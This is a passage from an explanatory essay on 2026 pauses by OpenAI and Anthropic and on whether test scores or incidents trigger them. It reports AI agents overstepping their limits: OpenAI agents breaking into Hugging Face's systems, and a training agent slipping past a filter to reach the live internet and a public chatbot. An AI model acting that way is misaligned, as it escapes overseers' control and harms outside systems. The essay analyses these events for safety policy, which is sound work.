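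Coordination also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose five developers each test a harmless model, and the test wrongly fails 5% of such models. There is about a 23% chance that at least one model fails and all five companies stop unnecessarily. A general exam score would be a poor trigger for this scheme because it flags so many harmless models. The paper uses tests for dangerous capabilities, and even those would need a quick second check before everyone stopped.

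OpenAI's proposed limits based on prediction loss and other measurements would also apply to several developers. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company hasn't set the exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the first check.

### What made companies stop in 2026

The first pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them restart one by one as it secured each one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In August, OpenAI gave two main reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, a dangerous-capability threshold the company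 had defined in advance. OpenAI said rapid progress in its research added urgency, but didn't mention a language or knowledge score.

The second halt began on September 20, when an agent in training got through a gap in a filter. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it reached the real internet and a public chatbot. OpenAI explained, in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the whole pause from September 20 to October 1. A false assumption about security triggered the halt, and exam scores again played no part in OpenAI's explanation.

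Incidents like these work more like fire alarms than test scores do. They are public, and a break-in is hard to dismiss as just a flaw in the test. Alexander feared that people would treat an AI escaping its limits as an ordinary computer problem, but that hasn't happened so far, at least inside OpenAI. However, an incident gives no advance warning of the harm it causes, so relying on incidents works only if the first ones do little harm.

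They didn't produce general agreement either. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. But President Trump, who had just agreed with China's leader to share information on AI dangers, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain disputed, but Grace was also right that some people would act anyway.

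Anthropic then slowed down without an incident prompting it. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that faster progress since about the summer was one of two things that convinced him to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) cites a decision to hold the company to a higher standard and mentions no test score or threshold. General progress therefore influenced Amodei's thinking, but no particular test score required the delay.

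If a company relies on its own judgment about whether to act on a crossed threshold, it may decide not to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what result would convince it of that. Some readers of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Others thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

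Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also doesn't cover what the extra work on security and alignment achieved, which was the delay's main purpose.

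Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones, which may slow progress more than its other new measure. Lifland's group estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two estimates aren't independent. In both, a two-week wait repeated for every model delays AI more than a single six-week pause, because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next.
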